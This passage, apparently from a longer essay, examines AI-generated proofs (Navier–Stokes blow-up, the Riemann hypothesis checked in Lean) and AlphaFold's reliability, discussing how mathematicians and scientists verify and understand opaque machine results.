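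He tried to make this more precise by asking how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct a solution. Here the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Sawin suggested the last hint and thought it would probably not be enough on its own. Gowers guessed that the full list would still be fairly short, because so much of the theory was already published.

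This is a useful way to compare proofs, but people write the hints after seeing the answer, so the list probably makes the discovery look easier than it was. Tsimerman warns against calling a completed proof obvious. Melanie Matchett Wood makes a more testable claim. She believes that the experts lacked a reason to look for a counterexample, and that the same group could have found it a month earlier if somebody had assembled them and told them to try.

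Wood also points out that one success cannot show how often AI systems claim a proof and are wrong. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems. Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether people learned something from the result. Number theory turned out to be more useful in discrete geometry than he and others had suspected, but a proof of the conjecture would probably have required new geometric tools, and the counterexample supplied none.

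### What OpenAI claimed about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f  and  ∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any external force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side adds up the effects of pressure, internal friction and outside pushing. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed.

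Engineers use these equations every day, but mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. Its speed might instead grow without limit in a finite time, which they call blow-up. Viscosity works against this because it evens out differences in velocity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling the question as one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. The official description lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution:

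- A and B: with no external force, a smooth flow always stays smooth, either in unlimited space (A) or in space that repeats like wallpaper (B).
- C and D: some smooth starting flow and smooth external force lead to a breakdown, in the same two settings.

OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, released on 8 September, claims a proof of C, from which D also follows. For any viscosity, it constructs a smooth force that acts only in a bounded region and for a limited time. The fluid starts at rest, and its greatest speed becomes unbounded as time approaches 1, while its total kinetic energy stays bounded. The paper leaves A and B open, because they concern fluids with no external force. (The next section returns to the unforced case.)

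### How the flow blows up

It is easy to find a force that produces a given flow, because one can put the flow into the equation and call whatever is left over f. But if the flow blows up, the leftover force will usually blow up too, and the problem allows only a smooth force. OpenAI's system therefore had to find a flow that blows up while the enormous terms in the equation cancel almost exactly.

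The flow is a vortex, a spinning column of fluid that shrinks towards a point. Fluid spirals in towards the axis and spins faster as it gets closer, like a skater pulling in her arms. It then flows away up or down the axis, making room for more. Friction carries some of the spin outwards, but the inflow brings in more than is lost.

Let τ be the time left before the blow-up. The column's radius shrinks in proportion to τ^(1/2) and its height in proportion to τ^(1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h). Suppose h is 0.005. By the time τ has fallen to a millionth of its earlier value, the column is 1,000 times narrower and about 930 times shorter, and the fluid in it moves about 1,070 times faster. The column's energy is proportional to its volume times the square of the speed, so it has fallen by a factor of about 800, which is how the speed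 can grow without limit while the energy stays bounded.

The column has to join a calmer flow outside it, and in the ring-shaped region between them the leftover force becomes infinite. The construction therefore adds pulses of small ripples to this region. Their velocities average to zero around the ring, but they still move momentum, because moving faster-spinning fluid outward or slower-spinning fluid inward has the net effect of carrying spin outward. The ripples can supply a push that would otherwise have to come from an external force.

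A tiny external force starts each pulse. The pulse grows because neighbouring layers of the vortex move at different speeds, and viscosity later damps it. The construction uses two families of pulses because both the spin and the momentum along the axis must balance. The pulses become finer as the blow-up approaches, and a long series of corrections removes errors until the leftover force is smooth.

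### Ten thousand agents in 88 hours

The unit distance proof came from a single answer by one model, though people later used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to improve the writing. The Navier–Stokes proof took a much larger system and more guidance. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company started on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. The company set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones, using a model still in training. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove A or B while others tried to prove C or D.

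OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems. Nearly 100 of them spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, and produced a proof of blow-up with no external force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and included the Euler result in their prompts. The researchers encouraged different groups to try different approaches, used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each, and passed these on to the others. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the researcher Dan Roberts compares this role to a bumble bee's.

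The successful group of about 10,000 agents finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. It had exchanged 2.7 million messages with the others in the Navier–Stokes effort. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write and check a formal proof in Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

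So people chose the problem, split up the work and decided which hints to circulate, but OpenAI says the hints came from the agents' own results. No one at the company needed to follow the finished proof to do any of this.

### What mathematicians had learned by late September

Few mathematicians doubted the result, mainly because of the Lean code. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it the most important proof by an AI model so far, provided that it held up to further scrutiny. (A later section looks at how well the paper and the code match.)

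In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (22 September 2026), James Maynard of Oxford says it has been very difficult to get any human understanding out of the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, complains that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, an essay written soon after the announcement, Gamburd (2026) notes that nobody had publicly claimed to have read all 166 pages, and that the Lean code ran to 616,000 lines.

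The paper's opening is better than these complaints suggest. About four pages describe the flow in physical terms, and another 18 outline the proof. They also explain some of the choices. For example, the vortex is slightly lopsided because in a perfectly symmetrical one nothing would make the pulses grow at the middle plane. A reader can therefore get a fair idea of why the flow blows up, and even of what would go wrong if one part were different. But the remaining 140 or so pages have to show that every error cancels, and specialists can't easily tell which steps contain an idea they could use on another problem until they have worked through those pages.

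### Where the ideas came from

People had been working towards this result for years. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach of using the external force to help produce a blow-up. Gamburd quotes Córdoba as saying that he and Martínez-Zoroa work with pencil and paper. About a year before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up their approach with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his spare time. With a lot of help from language models, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved in August that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They published rough drafts of this and two related results on 7 September, the day before OpenAI's announcement.

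Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about his and Alpöge's method than it admitted. He told NPR that there was "so much circumstantial evidence", and that the knowledge might have reached the agents rather than a person. Both men had used OpenAI's products in their work. OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour that started its effort was about them, and it recognises their priority for the forced Euler result. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before publication. It could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely.

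Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* says that both teams used the same broad approach, which according to Buckmaster almost nobody else was working on. OpenAI says that the proofs differ significantly, and points out that its Euler result needs no external force, whereas the other team's does. Both claims may be true, since two teams can use a smooth force to produce a blow-up and still build very different flows. OpenAI has a stake in denying access, and Buckmaster's evidence is circumstantial, so neither the denial nor the evidence settles whether anything passed between the teams.

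Using a force in this way was not new. The paper's section on earlier work credits several other sources, including an earlier paper by Buckmaster, but it does not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. Gamburd describes the proof's strategy as assembled by the machine from a human programme. According to the news site Forkast, Terence Tao saw no fundamental obstacle to extending Alpöge and Buckmaster's approach to the full Navier–Stokes equations. Gamburd recounts that Tao also reported that Buckmaster had explained the approach's main ideas to him in a half-hour phone call. This suggests that the core of a similar proof can be short enough to explain, even when a machine did much of the work.

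### Why one proof was easier to digest

| | Unit distances | Forced Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About the same as Sawin's paper, then a few pages after rewriting | 166 pages |
| Borrowed theory | Towers of number fields | Growth of waves in a moving fluid, and oscillations that supply a missing force |
| First check | By people | By Lean |
| Rewriting | By nine mathematicians before the announcement, then by Sawin | Still needed on 22 September, according to Gómez-Serrano |

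Length is the most obvious difference. Wang thought even the unit distance proof would have been harder to check if the simplified version had been a bit longer, because people would have been less willing to spend time on the details.

The kind of borrowing probably matters as much. The unit distance proof relies on towers whose existence number theorists had already proved, so an expert could take that theory as given and concentrate on the new connection with geometry. OpenAI's fluid proof also uses known techniques, but the agents had to fit them to a vortex designed for this one purpose and control every remaining error. Experts in fluid equations may recognise the techniques, but they still have to check the calculations.

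Timing makes the comparison less fair to the longer proof. OpenAI showed the unit distance proof to outside experts and released their simplified version alongside its own. But it published the fluid proof three days after the agents found it, during a race for credit, so some of the difficulty may come from hurried writing. Buckmaster, who called OpenAI's paper terribly written, was also dissatisfied with his own rushed drafts, though he thought their introduction at least contained all the key ideas.

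In August, before the fluid proof appeared, Gowers proposed a harder test for AI mathematics. He wanted to see AI prove theorems by methods that are new and surprising but seem natural in hindsight. Litt had called the unit distance argument "clever and natural", and Shankar considered it an extremely ingenious but very human proof. Nobody can judge the fluid proof in this way until people have read it closely enough to have that hindsight.

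## The Riemann hypothesis claim of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had worked on fluids with Tristan Buckmaster, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He published only the code, whereas OpenAI published its fluid proof as a long paper with supporting Lean code. Within a day, independent groups confirmed that Alpöge's code proves the hypothesis. By the end of the month nobody had documented a serious error, though nobody had reported reading the whole proof.

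### What the hypothesis says about primes

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number t, about one number in every ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Carl Friedrich Gauss estimated how many primes there are up to a given number by adding up these proportions. The first million numbers contain 78,498 primes, and Gauss's method gives about 78,627, which is 129 too many (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The Riemann hypothesis limits how large this error can get.

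In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the error with the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

This sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. The sum converges only when the real part of s is above 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every other complex number except 1. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Clear Hurdle in Quest to Decode Primes* (2022) explains that the extended function has easily found zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann proposed that all the other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

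He also found a formula for the number of primes up to x in which each of these zeros adds a wave. The real part of the zero determines how fast the wave grows. If every real part is 1/2, the waves grow roughly like √x, and Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that Gauss's error is then always less than

√x · ln x / 8π

for x above 2,657. For a million this limit is about 550. A single zero with real part 3/4 would eventually produce errors of roughly x^(3/4), which for x = 10^12 is a thousand times larger than √x.

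The generalised Riemann hypothesis is the same claim about a family of similar functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Number theorists use these functions to count primes of a particular kind, such as those that end in 7.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

AI systems had already made progress on the problem that year. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the share of zeros known to satisfy it from about 42% to 67%. On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that every zero lies at least some fixed distance from the line with real part 1. Experts found mostly familiar ideas in that proof, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that the mathematician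 Maksym Radziwiłł condensed its 49 pages to half a page within weeks.

Alpöge announced the claim in a four-page note on his website. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* says that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov proved that for equations such as y² = x³ − x, from the section on conjectures, the number of solutions for a prime p differs from p by at most 2√p. For this equation with p = 5, the difference is 2 and the limit is about 4.5.

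Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every value of x where the equation has a solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If each of these zeros repeats M times, there can be at most D/M of them, so a low degree and many repeats give a tight limit on the number of solutions. He differentiated the polynomial to prove that the zeros repeat. This doesn't carry over to whole numbers, because one can't differentiate a whole number.

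Alpöge wrote that he found a substitute for differentiation in a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he credited Claude with suggesting that the chain's length should be the square root of X, a quantity in the argument. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". In a footnote he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them, taken from a machine-written one, "might make zero sense".

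According to the note, as reported in Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), serious work began on 6 October, the breakthrough came on 15 November, and the generalised hypothesis followed a day later. Alpöge's account is the only public evidence of who did what. He works for Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public the day before he posted the note, and Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that the company declined to comment. He has said that a cynical reading of the timing is wrong. His admission that he doesn't understand parts of the proof does him no credit, so it is easier to believe than his praise for Claude.

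### Who checked the code

The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Someone who read one line a second without a break would need 201 days.

The formal statement is much shorter. Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems for Lean, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. In essence it is:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
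  (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In Lean, the Riemann hypothesis is defined as the statement that every zero of the zeta function other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part 1/2. The definition also excludes s = 1, because Lean assigns the function an arbitrary value there. Other people wrote this definition before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

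On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities used several independent proof checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an invalid argument. They ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that dozens of people also compiled the code without errors.

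Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his own checks. As Head Topics reports, he compiled every file and ran three independent checkers, the fastest of which accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes. He confirmed that the theorem is Mathlib's version of the hypothesis and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. He also tried to use the result to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

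On the first day, James Maynard of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct, and there is probably less doubt now. The joint statement of 21 November confirmed the formal statement, although Hindustan Times later reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had done so.

### Shorter code and first explanations

Alpöge at first said he had released only code because a written version came to more than 250,000 unreadable pages. On 23 November he said this number was a joke. He also admitted that the code was "full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up before releasing it.

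Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting everything the final theorems didn't use. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that this saved about 8% at most, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers also found that the main argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, including whole theories that Mathlib did not have.

Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with some colleagues and Claude, had more success. He expanded the definitions until the proof was one long, flat argument, simplified it across the old file boundaries and repackaged it. Some parts needed completely new arguments. His compact version compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary computer, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful one. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and on 25 November Sernau warned that no mathematician had read it through.

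| Version | Released | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's code | 20 November | 17.4 million lines |
| Rubinstein's explanation, second draft | 22 November | 265 pages, incomplete |
| Sernau's readable code | 25 November | About 300,000 lines |
| Sernau's compact code | 25 November | About 76,000 lines |
| Naskręcki's write-up | By about 30 November | 1,155 pages |
| Write-up by the rh-lean-roadmap project | By about 30 November | 1,687 pages |

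Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has done the most to explain the argument. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he wrote his draft with help from three AI systems, and it still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that he breaks the main argument into 15 steps and connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. Ordinary numbers show the same conflict, since a whole number divisible by 2^20 is either zero or at least 1,048,576. It also resembles Stepanov's conflict between repeated zeros and a low degree.

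By the end of November, people could describe the strategy and point to where the exponent 1/2 comes from. AI systems had written much of the two longest write-ups, and no one independent had reviewed either in full. *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, an opinion piece published in Defector in early December, says that Fields medallists are starting to understand the proof, but names none of them.

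Mathematicians disagreed about whether Alpöge should have released the proof in this state. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Frank Calegari defended Alpöge, using Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. He argued that Alpöge had found the right book and had not claimed to have written it in the traditional way. "Now the work on RH can begin," Calegari wrote. Maynard pointed out that mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and had wanted to know why it was true.

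Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, was in almost the opposite position, since he could presumably explain his own argument but nobody yet knew whether it was complete. On the same day he released a draft proof of about 900 pages, which he had worked on for nearly 12 years without AI. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes his warning that it was not fit for submission. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, found it credible and without major gaps, but others said it still had substantial ones.

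### What follows from relying on the proof

Many theorems in number theory begin with "if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true". A proof of that hypothesis removes the condition even if nobody understands the proof, and the theorems don't have to be proved again.

Gary Miller's test for prime numbers is an example. It checks whether a number n is composite by doing a short calculation with each of the numbers 2, 3, 4 and so on. Eric Bach proved that if the generalised hypothesis is true, then for every composite n, the calculation with some number below 2(ln n)² will show that n is composite. A 100-digit number therefore needs at most about 106,000 calculations, which a computer can finish quickly. If none of them shows that n is composite, then n is prime. Before November this conclusion depended on an unproved hypothesis, although another fast test, known since 2002, does not. Anyone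 who accepts Alpöge's proof can now drop the assumption.

Some theorems that assume a version of the Riemann hypothesis remain conditional. The decimal for 1/7 is 0.142857142857…, which repeats every six digits, the longest cycle possible for 7. Emil Artin's conjecture implies that infinitely many primes p have the longest possible cycle, p − 1 digits. Christopher Hooley proved this in 1967 by assuming a version of the Riemann hypothesis for functions that belong to certain number fields. Alpöge's theorem covers only Dirichlet L-functions, so Hooley's result is still conditional. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to some number fields, but not to all the ones Hooley needs. According to Root.cz, its proof also takes three outside results as axioms, and people still had to check that these match the published theorems.

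Someone who understood the original proof well could judge whether its method might also work for Hooley's functions, but the Lean check can't determine this. Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, told Scientific American that a proof would be "something like a Rosetta Stone" for connections between branches of mathematics. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he meant a proof that was both correct and understood.

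Mathematicians who rely on the proof immediately take little risk, because so many independent checkers have accepted it. They could reduce the risk further by continuing to state where they use the hypothesis, so that if someone found a flaw, everyone would know which theorems had become conditional again. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance before it considers awarding the prize.

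### Two claims that outsiders could not fully check

On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster also posted a 79-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations. They claim that a smooth flow can blow up with no external force, a case that OpenAI's September proof had left open. Unlike the Riemann proof, this one came with a paper that people could read. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the Lean library has about 600,000 lines, and that as of November nobody had independently checked the proof and its numerical part had not been released.

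The proof is missing a numerical certificate on which the result depends. Proofs of this type usually start from an approximate solution found by a computer, then use exact bounds on the errors to show that a true solution exists nearby. Until the certificate is available, a reader may be able to follow the argument but can't confirm that the numbers satisfy its conditions.

OpenAI released even less of its proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between elementary particles. Solving the corresponding Millennium problem requires constructing the theory rigorously and proving that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On 26 October OpenAI said that one of its models had proved that the theory exists. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee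 of five physicists examined it, although it released the model's work on two other problems the same day. The committee said it wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. At the end of October, outsiders therefore had neither the proof nor any code to run.

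## AlphaFold: relying on answers that come without a proof

Anyone with enough computing power can run a proof checker on Alpöge's 17 million lines of code. There is no such check for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its predictions are usually good, but only an experiment can confirm a particular one, so most users rely on how well the system has done on other proteins.

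### Predicting a shape and explaining how it folds

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and biologists call each link a residue. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does, for example by forming a pocket that fits one molecule and not another. Reading the sequence of residues is easy, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported that about 100,000 proteins had known structures, out of billions of known sequences.

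The protein folding problem includes several questions. AlphaFold answers one of them, which is what shape a given sequence ends up in. Others are how the chain gets there, which forces hold it together and why a particular change makes it fall apart. Someone could have a perfect catalogue of shapes and still be unable to answer these.

Some researchers had tried to work out a protein's shape from physics by simulating the forces between its atoms. The simulations needed too much calculation even for medium-sized proteins, and the models of the forces were not accurate enough. Others looked for clues in evolution. AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, combines evolutionary clues with some built-in geometry.

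### From a sequence to coordinates

AlphaFold 2 works roughly as follows:

1. Search programs find similar sequences from other organisms and line them up, so that matching residues share a column. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other. Columns that vary together are therefore a clue that two residues are close.
2. A neural network passes information back and forth between this alignment and a table with an entry for every pair of residues. The entries have to fit together. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart, so the network uses two sides of each triangle to correct the third.
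3. A second part of the network gives every residue a position and an orientation. All the residues start at the same point, and the network moves them step by step.
4. The whole network runs several times, each time starting from its previous output.
5. A small additional network gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the distances around it would match an experimental structure.

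DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental structures, and on some of an earlier version's own predictions.

AlphaFold's intermediate steps don't show how a protein folds, because the network moves the residues independently and often breaks the chain on the way, which a real protein can't do. At the end, a conventional physics program removes impossible bond angles and similar faults, but Jumper and colleagues found this doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

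### The 2020 blind test and later systems

Since 1994 research groups have competed every two years in CASP, a blind test of protein structure prediction. The organisers use proteins whose shapes experimenters have recently determined but not yet made public. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the backbone of the chain, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of residues, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold was typically off by less than the width of an atom. On 3,144 newer chains with no close match in the training data, its median error was 1.46 ångströms.

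AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) compared the two versions on 100 proteins without close relatives in the training data. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate, especially for complexes of several chains.

EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers over 260 million predictions. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that the database has added almost two million high-confidence complexes. Randolph writes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the system had largely done what DeepMind built it to do, and that outside researchers were already continuing the work. At the latest CASP, in Rome, a team from Nankai University and the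 National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several categories. 毛 and 杨 (2026) explain in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that the team's system runs several prediction programs and then chooses among their results.

### How users check a prediction

The best check is to determine the structure by experiment, but predictions are usually meant to avoid that work. Most users look at the confidence score instead. Across 10,795 chains, Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between a chain's score and the accuracy of its prediction. A low score can mean that the prediction is bad, or that there is no fixed shape to predict. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, low scores are to be expected in unstructured regions, where the chain stays loose.

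The score is less useful for choosing between similar answers. Users usually generate five candidate structures and keep the one with the highest score. Feldman and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's top-ranked candidate was the most accurate of the five only about 25% of the time, and AlphaFold 2's at most 35%. A random pick would be the most accurate 20% of the time. A wrong pick usually loses little accuracy because the five candidates are so alike, but in a few cases the loss was large.

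Users also know to be careful with some kinds of protein. AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops sharply when the alignment contains fewer than about 30 related sequences. It also does badly on parts of a protein whose shape depends mainly on contact with different chains. AlphaFold 3 gives a single static structure, even for proteins that switch between two or more shapes.

### Physics or remembered patterns

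If AlphaFold had learned how forces hold a protein together, damaging the sequence badly enough should change the prediction. Feldman and colleagues tested this on 200 proteins. They replaced 5% to 70% of the residues, concentrating on the middle of the sequence and choosing the most harmful substitutions, such as a large water-loving residue in place of a small oily one. They compared AlphaFold 3's predictions for the damaged and original sequences.

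AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins, on average, after the researchers replaced 40% of the residues. It also did so for most of these proteins after they deleted 10%. The predicted contacts between chains were more sensitive, and about half had changed by the 20% level, even though AlphaFold 3's average confidence was still above the usual threshold for a good prediction. The researchers also took 15 proteins known to switch shape and altered the positions that cause the switch, and the predictions again changed little.

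Feldman and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold 3 relies heavily on memorised structures, which is plausible, but their experiment doesn't establish it. Nobody made the damaged proteins in a laboratory to check their shapes, although it is hard to believe that many would stay the same. Predictions for proteins with no close relative in the training data were just as insensitive to damage as the others, so the network can't simply be recalling the nearest known sequence. It may have learned general types of fold. The alignment may also mask the damage, since it still contains many undamaged relatives. ESMFold, a less accurate system that doesn't use an alignment, changed its predictions after much less damage.

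The training data may also explain this. Jumper and colleagues write that AlphaFold learns to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. For example, it can leave the right gap for a zinc atom without predicting the atom. The data bank consists almost entirely of stable proteins, so the network has had very little chance to learn what an unstable one looks like.

The researchers also found that AlphaFold 3's confidence scores were higher when the archive already held a similar structure before training. They take this as a sign that the score partly measures familiarity. Familiar shapes should score higher if the predictions for them are better, but it is a fault if the score stays high for a familiar shape that the altered protein no longer has.

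### Sullivan on opacity and evidence

Nobody can follow how AlphaFold's millions of adjustable numbers produce a particular shape. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding the world with a model is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world, rather than this kind of opacity.

Her first example is completely transparent. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a board and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated, which shows that mild preferences could segregate a city. To find out whether they actually did, researchers had to study where people choose to live, because knowing more about the coins would not have helped.

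Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already had good evidence that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs attention.
- Another, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, apparently because doctors test for that routinely. This suggests that it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
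- The third guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its makers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also picks up grooming and the way people pose.

The networks are equally opaque but provide different amounts of understanding, so Sullivan concludes that the difference comes from the evidence. The comparison does show that evidence matters, but not that opacity is harmless, since all three networks might provide more understanding if people could see how they worked. Other philosophers have objected that lack of evidence and opacity can't be treated as separate problems. To be sure that the skin cancer network responds to the mole and not to something incidental in the photographs, people have to find out which features it uses, which means understanding the network better.

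Jensen (2026) raises a different objection in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*. She thinks these models are already well grounded in data, but that people don't know the causes behind the patterns the models find. She therefore classes them as phenomenological models, which, like Balmer's formula, describe what happens without explaining it.

Sullivan's question has two answers for AlphaFold. The blind tests are strong evidence that its predictions match the shapes of natural proteins, and a biologist can use a shape to understand how a protein does its job. There is much less evidence that anything in the network matches the forces that fold the chain, and the mutation experiments count against it. Her account therefore leads to a sensible conclusion, but her critics also have a point, because researchers had to damage 200 proteins to learn what the network responds to and couldn't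 find out by inspecting the network itself.

### Duede on discovery and justification

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) uses Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification to argue that a neural network's opacity is a problem when scientists treat its output as a finding. He argues that the opacity doesn't matter if the output only suggests what to investigate and scientists justify the eventual finding in some other way.

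One of Duede's examples is the theorem about knots from the section on conjectures, which is justified by its proof and not by the network used to decide where to look. In another, researchers trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the network scored 0.85, against 0.583 for the best existing theory. The researchers compared its maps with known physical quantities and found three, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions. Duede argues that the improved theory is justified by its own physics and its own success, regardless of how the network worked.

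He considers the objection that the mathematicians did interpret the knot network, because they measured how much each input mattered. He answers that they could have found the same thing by trying different combinations of inputs, and that the proof doesn't depend on the measurement anyway. A harder problem is that people check only the ideas they get from the network. If its output leads them away from a good idea, no later proof or experiment will show what they missed.

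Some uses of AlphaFold fit Duede's account well. Crystallographers use a predicted shape as a first guess when they interpret X-ray measurements, and the measurements then confirm or correct it. Chemists use predicted shapes to choose which compounds to test as possible drugs. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that AlphaFold 2's structures led to about as many new binding molecules as experimental structures did, and that the molecules were about as good. Laboratory tests, not AlphaFold, showed that the molecules bind.

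But many users simply take a structure from the database and build on it. Duede gives protein folding as an example of outputs that need justification. He thinks success on test data usually falls short of what a scientific discipline requires, and that opacity prevents scientists from examining the reasons behind an output.

Others are more willing to accept such answers as knowledge. Zakharova (2025) argues that scientific knowledge can be "strongly opaque to humans" if it is properly integrated into the collective work of science. Song similarly traces AlphaFold's reliability to its many connections with other scientific products and communities in *Examining the Reliability of AI Predictive Knowledge*. This argument seems right for ordinary proteins, because thousands of laboratories would probably have noticed if the predictions were often badly wrong. It is less reassuring for a kind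 of protein that few people have tested.

### A track record instead of a certificate

A certificate, such as Cole's pair of factors, proves that one particular answer is right. AlphaFold's record gives us good reason to expect most predictions of a certain kind to be right, but it can't prove that any particular one is.

The record also supports a new prediction only to the extent that the new case resembles the old ones. Balmer's formula worked for the lines he could check but not for n = 3. Similarly, thousands of accurate predictions for natural proteins are weak evidence about a heavily mutated one. A user therefore has to know something about proteins to judge whether the record applies, even if she knows nothing about the network.

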